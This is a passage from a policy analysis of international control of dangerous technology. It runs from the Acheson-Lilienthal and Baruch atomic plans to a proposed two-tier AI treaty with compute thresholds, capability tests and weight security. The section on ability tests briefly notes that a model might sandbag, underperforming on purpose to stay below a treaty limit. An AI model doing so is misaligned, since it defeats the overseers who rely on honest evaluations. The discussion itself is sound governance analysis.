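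Even Louis Aubert, who helped devise the French plan, did not fully believe in it. T. R. Davies cites a private note in which Aubert called common action against aggressors "unreal" and saw the proposal as a tactic for winning over public opinion. The plan did not win over the British or American public, the British government ignored it, and the conference went back to an older draft treaty.

A new French government tried again in November 1932 and asked for less. It proposed that countries in continental Europe should keep only militias without offensive weapons. Heavier weapons would stay in their country of origin under an international commission, for use by international forces. General Maxime Weygand complained that this would leave France defenceless. Germany had walked out of the conference that July, so it was not there to discuss the plan, and few people in London or Washington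 saw how much France was conceding. By September 1933 the French had dropped the international force. They offered instead to start destroying their heavy weapons after a four-year trial of inspection. Germany, by then under Hitler, left for good in October, and the conference broke up in June 1934.

The French plan failed because states did not agree to it, but it also fell short on other conditions. Nobody defined in numbers which weapons would be reserved for the League. The League never obtained a bomber, and the rules for common action made a quick response to a breach unlikely. Experience with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles also gave little reason to expect one. French intelligence officers knew well before the conference that Germany was training military pilots in the Soviet Union and secretly acquiring forbidden weapons, and French delegates threatened several times to publish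 the evidence. France had detected the breach in time, but nobody stopped Germany from rearming.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The atomic bomb revived the idea. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to consider how to control atomic energy. The American government wanted a plan to take to the commission, and five consultants wrote one in about seven weeks. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own everything needed to make a bomb. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the government committee above the consultants, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. The IAEA credits much of the thinking to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director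 of the Los Alamos laboratory.

#### Why inspectors were not enough

The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. But most of the steps toward a nuclear power station are also steps toward a bomb. If a treaty banned bombs but let states own the mines and plants, inspectors would have to find out what each state meant to do with them. The consultants concluded unanimously that inspectors alone could not do this.

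Barnard and colleagues pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a kind of factory they have never heard of. Inspectors would have to know as much as the people trying to fool them, but good scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing other people's work. One plant that separated uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would check the staff as well as the instruments. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

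They were even more worried about rivalry. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, which would confirm the neighbour's suspicions. Inspectors could not remove that fear while each state owned plants it could convert to making bombs.

The consultants proposed changing what the law forbade. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the example of a uranium mine. If states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to follow the ore and prove that somebody misused it. But if only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is illegal from the day it opens, whatever its stated purpose, and so serves as what the consultants called a "red light". In terms of the inequality S + R < B, ownership by the authority would shorten S, the time other states need to see a breach, because nobody would have to establish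 a motive. It would probably also shorten R, since there would be less to argue about.

The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and on rich deposits occurring in relatively few places. An authority that controlled uranium would control the start of every known route to a bomb.

#### What states could keep

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* classed four activities as dangerous: mining and refining uranium (and, to a lesser extent, thorium); enriching uranium; making and extracting plutonium; and research on atomic explosives. Only the international authority would be allowed to do these. It would research atomic explosives itself so that it would be the first to know of any new way to make them.

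States and companies could do the rest, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run small reactors that produced too little plutonium to matter. They could also run large power stations of up to a million kilowatts on fuel leased from the authority, though the consultants regarded these as a marginal case. The plants that made this fuel would generate about as much power as the stations that burned it, so the authority would generate about half of all atomic power.

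The consultants left so much to states because they thought a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would eventually lose public support. They also wanted the authority's scientists to have colleagues outside it, because they feared the organisation would become inbred. They warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed" and that nobody should trust an authority that couldn't keep redrawing it. They were right to worry, since they also wrote in the report that people might never learn to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Controlling uranium would still have worked, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

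Some inspection would remain. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes geologists who would survey the world for uranium, and engineers who would visit licensed reactors partly to help and partly to inspect. If the authority suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it might present its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the state to open the site. The consultants thought a secret programme would be hard to hide anyway, because it would need everything from a mine to a bomb factory. Their argument relied on the size of the industry in 1946, when the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee was enormous, but they noted that no law of nature required such plants to stay so large.

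#### Plants in many countries

All the dangerous nuclear plants were in the United States at the time, and other countries had only American good intentions to protect them against misuse. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes that the international authority spread its plants and stockpiles over many countries to keep a "strategic balance".

The consultants did not expect the authority to defend its plants, because a United Nations guard would be too weak to resist the army of the country around it. If a government seized the plants on its territory, however, other governments could use the similar plants on theirs to arm in turn. They would also notice the seizure almost immediately. The consultants estimated that the state would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, so other governments would have nearly all of that time to respond.

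That margin existed because bombs take time to make. The authority would keep its stocks of bomb material small and, where it could, in a form unsuitable for weapons. A state that seized a data centre holding the weights of a finished model would not face that delay, unless the authority had found a way to lock the weights.

Spreading the plants also carries a risk that the consultants mention only indirectly. If the plan collapsed, many countries would have the means to make bombs, instead of just one. The consultants accepted this risk for the sake of reassurance, and a country that feared the United States might well have agreed, though an American had less reason to.

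#### How safe was "denatured" fuel?

The licensed power stations were acceptable only because the authority would denature their fuel by mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element. The two isotopes differ in weight but have the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. The consultants thought a state that diverted the fuel from one large power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

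Newspaper readers took this to mean that science had found a cure for the bomb. To correct the impression, the general in charge of the American bomb programme called together twelve of its leading scientists, including Oppenheimer. In their statement of 9 April, printed in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they wrote that a state would need a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to undo the denaturing. Building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. If the plant were already built, bomb production could begin in earnest after some months. The scientists would not rely on denaturing for even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed. They added that denatured material would in some cases still explode, though with much less force.

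Even with denaturing, the safety of the lower tier therefore depended on a thorough search for hidden plants. The scientists said that denaturing could not remove the danger of atomic war by itself.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that people believed in denaturing at the time but says that it is not technically possible. This is right for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium. Diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 makes it useless for a practical bomb until somebody enriches it again, and most nuclear power stations run on such fuel. But in 1977 the American government revealed that it had exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. If the authority had leased out denatured plutonium in the 1950s, it would have put weapons material into the lower tier in the belief that it was safe.

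### Baruch, Gromyko and the collapse

The State Department published the report in March 1946 as a basis for discussion, not as policy. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch wanted changes. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he may have wanted a plan of his own, more protection for the United States if the Soviet Union cheated, and more room for private business.

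The consultants had written about danger signals but had not settled what would happen after one. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, they studiously avoided the question of the veto, the right of each of the five great powers to block action by the UN Security Council. Baruch thought punishment was the central issue. In his June 1946 speech, known as *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, could include atomic attack. In *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, reported Baruch's statement that the veto must not protect states that broke their agreements on atomic weapons.

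Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over penalties addressed a real gap. If the Soviet Union or the United States could veto any penalty against itself, the authority would have no legal way to answer a breach by either of the states that mattered most. But a state that gave up its veto would have to trust the majority, and most members of the United Nations were friends of the United States. The proposal made it more likely that breaches would be answered in time, but made it much harder to get states to agree to the plan. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech, then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

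The fight over the veto may also have been unnecessary. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only serious sanction against a great power would be the threat of war, which other states could make without a Security Council vote.

Baruch also moved mining and refining from the authority to private companies. This weakened the best feature of the original plan, which was that any uranium mine outside the authority's control was proof of a violation. If companies may mine uranium, inspectors have to track the ore again.

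#### The Soviet answer

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946), which proposed banning atomic weapons without creating an international authority to own the plants. States would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and only the United States had any. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, one committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would monitor compliance. The great powers would keep their veto.

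Gromyko's plan was close to the system that Barnard and colleagues had dismissed as hopeless. In July he defended it by arguing that the Americans greatly exaggerated what inspection could do. According to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, he told a committee that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could. He denied that his plan relied solely on punishment by individual nations, since the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

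#### Who gives up what first

The two governments could not agree on the order of events. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets insisted that states abolish atomic weapons before setting up an authority, arguing that the United States could otherwise use its bombs to press others into accepting its terms. The Americans would reduce their arsenal only in stages, as international control took effect.

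Whichever side acted first would be exposed if the other backed out. If the United States destroyed its bombs first and the Soviet Union then refused to admit the authority, the United States would have given up its advantage for nothing. Baruch's plan instead began with a survey of Soviet raw materials. If the Americans backed out after the survey, they would have a map of Soviet resources and would still have their bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could stop at any point.

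The consultants had built in much of this advantage before Baruch arrived. Their plan let the United States keep making bombs at the start. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also assured readers that the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition. American senators would want that assurance before voting for the plan, but it would also give Soviet leaders, who could read the report because it was on public sale, a good reason to refuse.

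The Americans worried mainly about what they would reveal. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save another country up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. The consultants expected the American monopoly to fade over five to twenty years whatever happened. It ended in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they wrote, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the American plutonium bomb during the war, so the condition that the holder keeps others from getting what it has was already failing before anyone proposed an international holder.

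The Commission approved the American principles in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention amounted to a rejection, because the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The vote also showed Soviet leaders how an authority without a veto would probably treat them. The talks continued for some years without result. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, and by 1959 the world's nuclear arsenals held more than 10,000 weapons.

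Neither side had much faith in the talks by then. Zaidi and Dafoe believe the American government had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Historians think much the same of the Soviet proposal. A collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

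States never agreed to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Its line between dangerous and safe activities would also have needed revision because of plutonium, and it left open who would respond to a violation. States did not agree to Baruch's version either, mainly because of disputes over the veto and the order of disarmament. Gromyko's plan would have failed even if every state had signed it, because its means of detecting violations were inadequate and the Soviet Union could have blocked action against its own.

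The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, mostly inspects plants that states own, an approach the consultants had thought hopeless. It has done better than they predicted. Nine states are known or believed to have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. But inspection did not restrain the great powers, the rivals the consultants had in mind.

### The McCloy-Zorin principles

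The idea came up again in September 1961, when John McCloy, an American negotiator who had sat on Acheson's committee, and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for complete disarmament. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and the safety of their citizens, which is Lord Davies's rule almost word for word. They would also supply men for a United Nations peace force with "agreed types of armaments". The plan would eliminate all nuclear weapons, so the peace force would be stronger than any state without holding the most powerful weapons people knew how to make. The UN General Assembly welcomed the principles that December.

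McCloy and Zorin could agree because they left out the hardest question, which was whether inspectors could check the weapons that states kept as well as those they destroyed. McCloy wanted these checks because a state might have hidden some weapons. Zorin refused because the Soviet government saw counting the remaining weapons while states were still armed as licensed espionage. The principles therefore included no agreed way to detect hidden weapons, and without one there was no treaty. The same problem would arise under any two-tier arrangement for AI in which inspectors watched the authority's former suppliers but had no right to look for what states had kept back.

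### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic negotiations for lessons about technologies such as AI. Their most encouraging finding is that a plan that sounds absurdly ambitious can become official policy. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history, and influential people in its government seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to widespread fear of the technology and to a world war that had discredited ordinary politics. Well-known scientists also argued for the plan in public.

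Support for international control did not last. Some people backed it out of conviction, and others because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe think that such a plan may need the support of people who care mainly about national power. These supporters will ask what happens if the other side cheats, and their amendments may make the plan unacceptable to that side, as Baruch's did. Secrecy also hindered the effort, and officials often improvised with poor information.

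Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure of 1946 to have been "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The United States and the Soviet Union had clashing interests around the world and had been losing trust in each other since early 1945, so a better text would probably not have saved the plan. The case is much weaker evidence about whether an authority could have guarded its plants or caught a cheating state, because the negotiators never got that far. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is one episode, which a single large shock might have turned another way, and that historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet one.

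Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences between atomic energy and AI, most of which make AI look harder to control. Governments owned nearly all the atomic plants in 1946, while private companies build most AI and a large part of the economy already uses it. Other states can detect a nuclear test from far away. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI would level off, as that of nuclear arsenals did. The risk of an AI accident is also harder to picture than the danger of atomic weapons was in 1946, when everybody at the talks had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

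Two of the differences favour international control of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their economic systems were less opposed. The second difference matters because Soviet leaders in 1946 were asked to let foreign managers run part of their industry. China already has private technology companies, foreign investors and a large trade with the United States, so its government would find an internationally owned data centre less alien, though it might still not want one on its territory.

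## Where the line between the two tiers would run

The French plan of 1932 used letters as placeholders for its aircraft weight limits. Draft treaties on AI give numerical thresholds, all in training compute, though Scher and colleagues describe theirs as guesses. They would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A treaty could also reserve for the international authority any system that comes close to the best in existence. Each of these ways of defining "most capable" puts some systems in the wrong tier.

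### The numbers in the drafts

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. States would ban all systems above it, and developers working between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safety rules. Scher and colleagues chose the same upper limit two years later, though better methods had made it looser by then. Under their draft, a developer training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Both drafts ban systems above the upper limit instead of giving them to an authority, but a two-tier treaty would need a similar compute limit.

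Governments have written higher limits into law, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two of them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

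| Rule | Limit in FLOP | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft | 10²¹ | Safety regulation |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on building, holding and using |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10²³ | Ban on further training of models older than the treaty |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on training new models |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Tests, risk assessment, incident reports, security |
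| US executive order (revoked) | 10²³ for biology, 10²⁶ for the rest | Reports to the government |

The European and American limits mostly trigger tests and reports, so companies lose some time and money if a limit is badly placed. In a two-tier treaty, a developer would lose its model if the limit were too low, and a dangerous system would stay under national control if it were too high.

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. With 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for its 400-billion-weight model, a developer could therefore train a model of only 11 billion weights within the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

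The drafters also have to define an operation. Miotti defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers do most of their training on numbers with fewer bits to save time, so they might argue that most of a run doesn't count under this definition. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every operation in whatever format the developer used, or the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

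### Compute, ability or rank

Drafters like compute because developers know how much a training run will use before it starts. Large runs are expensive, so companies plan them in advance, and whoever owns the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data. A developer also can't cut the compute much without getting a worse model, unless it has found a better method. Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, a lower error usually goes with greater ability, and a more able model is usually more dangerous, but each of these relationships is loose. They would use a compute limit only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer testing. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, likewise oppose letting compute directly settle high-stakes decisions,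 which would surely include whether a state may own a model.

A compute limit misses small models that are unusually capable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data and new model designs among the ways to increase capability without more compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers raised the best accuracy on one test from 81.8 to 84.4 percent in under a year while cutting the operations required by 42 percent. Those models needed only 10 to 18 billion operations, a figure so small that it must refer to running the models rather than training them. The example shows how quickly efficiency can improve, but it is weak evidence that a small model could match a leading general-purpose one. A more immediate problem is that most commercial developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate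 it. A treaty would first have to make companies disclose it.

Tests of ability come closer to measuring what people fear. A treaty might reserve for the authority any system that can break into well-defended networks unaided, or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. But it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. Heim and Koessler note that rewording a question slightly can change a model's results a lot, and that researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. A company could pick tests that suit it or train a model to score badly. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A state whose army wanted to keep a model would have a strong reason to help it score below the treaty's limit.

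A line based on ability also can't be applied before training, because the developer learns which side of the line a model is on only after building it. If the model is above the line and the treaty bans building such models, the developer has broken the treaty by accident. If the treaty bans only holding them, the developer has to hand over or delete a model that its staff could already have copied. Some researchers favour a hybrid measure called effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for gains from better methods. But somebody has to measure those gains against a chosen test, so the same disputes over tests would arise.

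A line defined relative to the most advanced models would move as those models improved. The EU AI Act comes close to having such a line, because it defines "high impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed different training compute thresholds. By the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A line at one tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, about 14 to 16 new models a year. These figures are rough, because the forecast assumes that trends in data from 2017 to 2023 will continue. It also assumes that nobody bans such training, so for a two-tier treaty it suggests that a fixed line would stop more projects every year,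 while a relative line would stop a fairly constant number.

A line based on rank would release systems to states as stronger ones appeared, even though the older systems had become no safer. Kumar and Manning estimate that compute for leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, today's largest model would fall below the one-tenth line in 17 to 20 months, and states could then have it regardless of what it could do. If only the authority built the most capable systems, its own training runs would set the limit for everyone else. A larger run would entitle states to larger runs too, so a cautious authority might stop building just to hold them back.

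A workable treaty would probably combine a compute limit with tests. In the EU, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that it poses no systemic risk. A two-tier version might require all training runs above the limit to take place at the authority, which would test the models and release to states any it found harmless. States would also submit some smaller models for testing, as Scher and colleagues propose for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. This system would work better for large harmless models than for small dangerous ones, because no authority could test every small model.

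### Published models already above the limit

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are well above the proposed limit, and both developers have published the weights. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of those were open-weight too.

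Miotti's draft bans possessing systems above the limit as well as building them. DeepSeek-R1 is above the limit, so everyone with a copy would be in breach as soon as the ban took effect, and nobody could find all the copies. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using published models and restrict only further training of them, to 10²³ FLOP.

That restriction still leaves room for a good deal of further training. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the training developers do after the main run usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run itself. For DeepSeek-R1 that would be 4 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows if inspectors approve. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that changes made after the main run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. DeepSeek has already made many such changes to this model, so another round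 might gain much less. Still, a state could adapt it to military work without breaking the limit.

States would therefore keep every model published before the treaty took effect, even those above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, along with whatever they could build under it. The strongest model published by that date would set the real ceiling of the lower tier. In late 2026 the published models include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which are much newer than DeepSeek-R1, and each release during the negotiations could raise the ceiling again. Before agreeing on anything else, governments that wanted a low ceiling would have to stop developers from publishing strong models.

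The line could also sit just above the strongest published model. No state would then start out in breach just for having downloaded a published model, and the authority would only have to collect models whose developers had not released the weights. But states could train new models up to the higher limit with better methods than earlier developers had, which could make the new models more capable than the old ones. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they wanted a margin for such improvements.

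### Cases that are hard to place

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, as do Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. A compute limit would put both models of a pair in the same tier. Fable might pass a test of dangerous abilities because it refuses to help, while Mythos might fail. But anyone who holds the weights can leave out the filters around a model or retrain it until it stops refusing, so the authority would have to test the weights with the safeguards off and put both models in the same tier. The safeguards would matter later, when the authority decided which answers a hospital or a ministry could get from a model kept in the authority's own data centre.

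The software around a model can change its score even more than safeguards do. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs a set of game-like puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard software. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information it works from. If the treaty had set the line at 80 percent, the same weights would have been on both sides of it. The safest rule would use the best score anyone can get. Even then, someone might find a better method a year later, and a model would cross the line without any change to its weights. Scher and colleagues expect this problem and would have their inspectors track new ways of prompting old models. An authority would also need to set the line well below the level it considered dangerous.

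Some systems are dangerous in only one field. A program that designs proteins, for example, would not appear in a ranking of general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and that the quality of their data matters much more. For this reason, the American limit for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. But Heim and Koessler doubt that compute limits suit such tools, because too many laboratories could reach a low limit and researchers know little about how the danger grows with compute. For biology, the authority would need a separate list of abilities and tests, and would have to apply them to small systems that states otherwise kept freely.

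A large number of permitted systems might also do what one forbidden system could. Training compute doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a state that used 10²⁴ FLOP to run it would get five trillion tokens, as much text as 50 million books. Copies can divide up a search for flaws in a large body of software, but they may help much less with a problem that depends on one difficult idea that none of them can find. Testing a single copy would miss what a thousand could do together, and testers who tried teams of copies would have to decide how large a team to test.

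Scher and colleagues focus on training because inspectors can detect a new training run more easily than they can tell what running models are being used for. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is less safe with the stronger models of late 2026. A two-tier treaty may also need to limit how much computing a state can use to run its models, which would affect ordinary businesses far more than a limit on training.

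### The same weights in a hospital and an army

A hospital might use a model to summarise medical records and pick out patients who need urgent care. With different typed instructions, an army's targeting staff could use the same weights to summarise intercepted messages and pick out people to attack. If a treaty let hospitals hold a strong model but banned armies from having one, an army would only need to duplicate a hospital's copy.

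A line based on ability or compute avoids this difficulty, much as a tonnage limit applied to an aircraft whatever it carried. Miotti's ban covers "civilian or military" systems alike, so inspectors would not have to establish what anyone intended. But the hospital and the army would both lose the strong model. Scher and colleagues therefore allow exceptions. Their technical body could permit and supervise training for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work that it considers safe, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. But software that helps a car recognise pedestrians could also help an armed drone find them, so the technical body would have to judge what others could do with a system, whatever the applicant wanted it for.

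Most current military AI could stay national under limits like these. Programs that recognise vehicles in aerial photographs, filter radar signals or predict when an engine will need repair do one job and, like drone guidance, need fairly little computing. Armies could also keep translation and planning tools that run on published models or on new ones below the line. They would lose their own copies of the strongest general-purpose models. If the line included a test of hacking ability, they would probably also lose their best tools for breaking into networks. Armies might still send questions to the authority's models, but they would depend on its consent during a war.

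Military data centres would have to keep to the same limits as civilian ones, including those on training compute. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive sites and use more automated checks there.

International talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, deal with a different problem. Governments hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms causing excessive suffering. Its protocol on blinding lasers is typical in banning states from using lasers designed to blind people or transferring them to anyone. As Scher and colleagues point out, the protocol is not designed to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident.

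The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not agree on any limits. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will use the two extra years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had failed to start negotiations on rules against machines that kill without human control. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

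The experts will help determine which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate. A News reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of the rest. These rules would apply to weapons, not to the general-purpose models in a defence ministry's data centre, so a state could follow them and still own the most capable AI in the world. Limiting a state to lower-tier AI would not stop it from building a drone that selects people to attack.

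### Who may move the line

Any line needs regular revision, partly because the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Miotti proposed that member states review the limits at least once a year and that a new agency have the power to adjust them. He expected the limits to fall as methods improved, though the agency could lift the upper one if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

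Scher and colleagues would put a technical body in charge, under a council that at first consists only of the United States and China. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. The other states would attend a review conference every three years and could recommend changes in between.

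Either of the two powers could therefore block a change to the limit in either direction. The veto would still favor a looser limit, because a fixed limit allows more capable systems as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, three years of deadlock would have the same effect as raising the limit 27-fold. Scher and colleagues hope to prevent much of this loosening by banning research into better methods. A consensus rule like the one in Geneva would make deadlock even more likely, since any of 128 states could cause it.

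Heim and Koessler think regulators should reconsider compute limits at least every couple of months. They see better methods as a reason to lower a limit, although a lower limit also covers more universities and small companies. They see better defences, or evidence that models of a certain size are harmless, as reasons to raise it. Cheaper chips do not change what developers can build with a given amount of compute, but they let more people reach the limit.

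When the EU lowers its limit, more companies have to test their models and report on them. If a two-tier treaty lowered its line, a model that an army held lawfully in March could belong to the authority in June. By then the army might have trained its staff to use the model, built other software around it and made dozens of copies. The treaty could let owners keep their existing models, but each reduction would then apply only to new models, and the old ones would stay in the lower tier permanently. Raising the line would be much easier, but if the authority released a model and later found it dangerous, it could not get the weights back.

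## What holding an AI system involves

The authority would start with none of the systems above the treaty's capability limit, wherever that limit was set. It would have to take them over from the companies that own them or build its own. It would then have to protect them from the world's best spies, in a data centre on some state's territory.

### Taking over models or building new ones

A takeover would be faster, because copying a model takes minutes. If the American government ordered a few companies to hand over their weights, the authority could have the strongest systems in the world within a day. Paying for them would be hard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect their models, puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic's at $380 billion in February, with about $900 billion expected for Anthropic by the summer. Member states could pay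 for only the models above the line, but much of the companies' value comes from those models.

Each company would also have to delete its own copies. Inspectors could watch it wipe its servers but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy on a drive elsewhere. The staff would be even harder to transfer, since researchers can resign and take their knowledge of how to train the next model. Without these researchers, the authority could run the systems it had collected but might not be able to improve them.

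*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes what it would take to build the systems instead. Its authors, researchers from Oxford and some twenty other institutions, propose a partnership of middle-sized economies without the United States or China. The partnership would compete with American and Chinese developers rather than replace them, but an authority would also need chips, researchers, data and a great deal of money.

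Chips would be the worst shortage. In October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, but American companies will have bought many more by then. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership could not match American or Chinese spending in the short term, but they hope better methods and a narrower focus would make up some of the difference.

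One projection is that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These figures extend past trends and come with a warning about their reliability. Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 to $10 billion as early as 2026. A developer also needs many experiments and several training runs for each generation of models, so its yearly budget would exceed the cost of one run.

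The supply of researchers looks better. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that number includes people who left for American companies long ago, and a researcher can be highly cited without having trained a very large model. Most training data is public, though companies pay experts to write and label the most valuable examples and keep those private.

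A partnership without the United States and China would probably stay behind for years. Abecassis and colleagues think it would still be worth having, because its members would depend less on foreign suppliers. But an authority meant to control the most capable systems would fail at its main task if it were behind. Even if every company stopped training on the day the treaty took effect, their existing models would stay ahead until the authority caught up. It would therefore have to collect or lock away those models, whether or not it also built new ones.

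### Keeping the weights from thieves

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how attackers might steal weights. It interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each describing the attackers that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Not specified |
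| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their standard operations | Four |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Eight |

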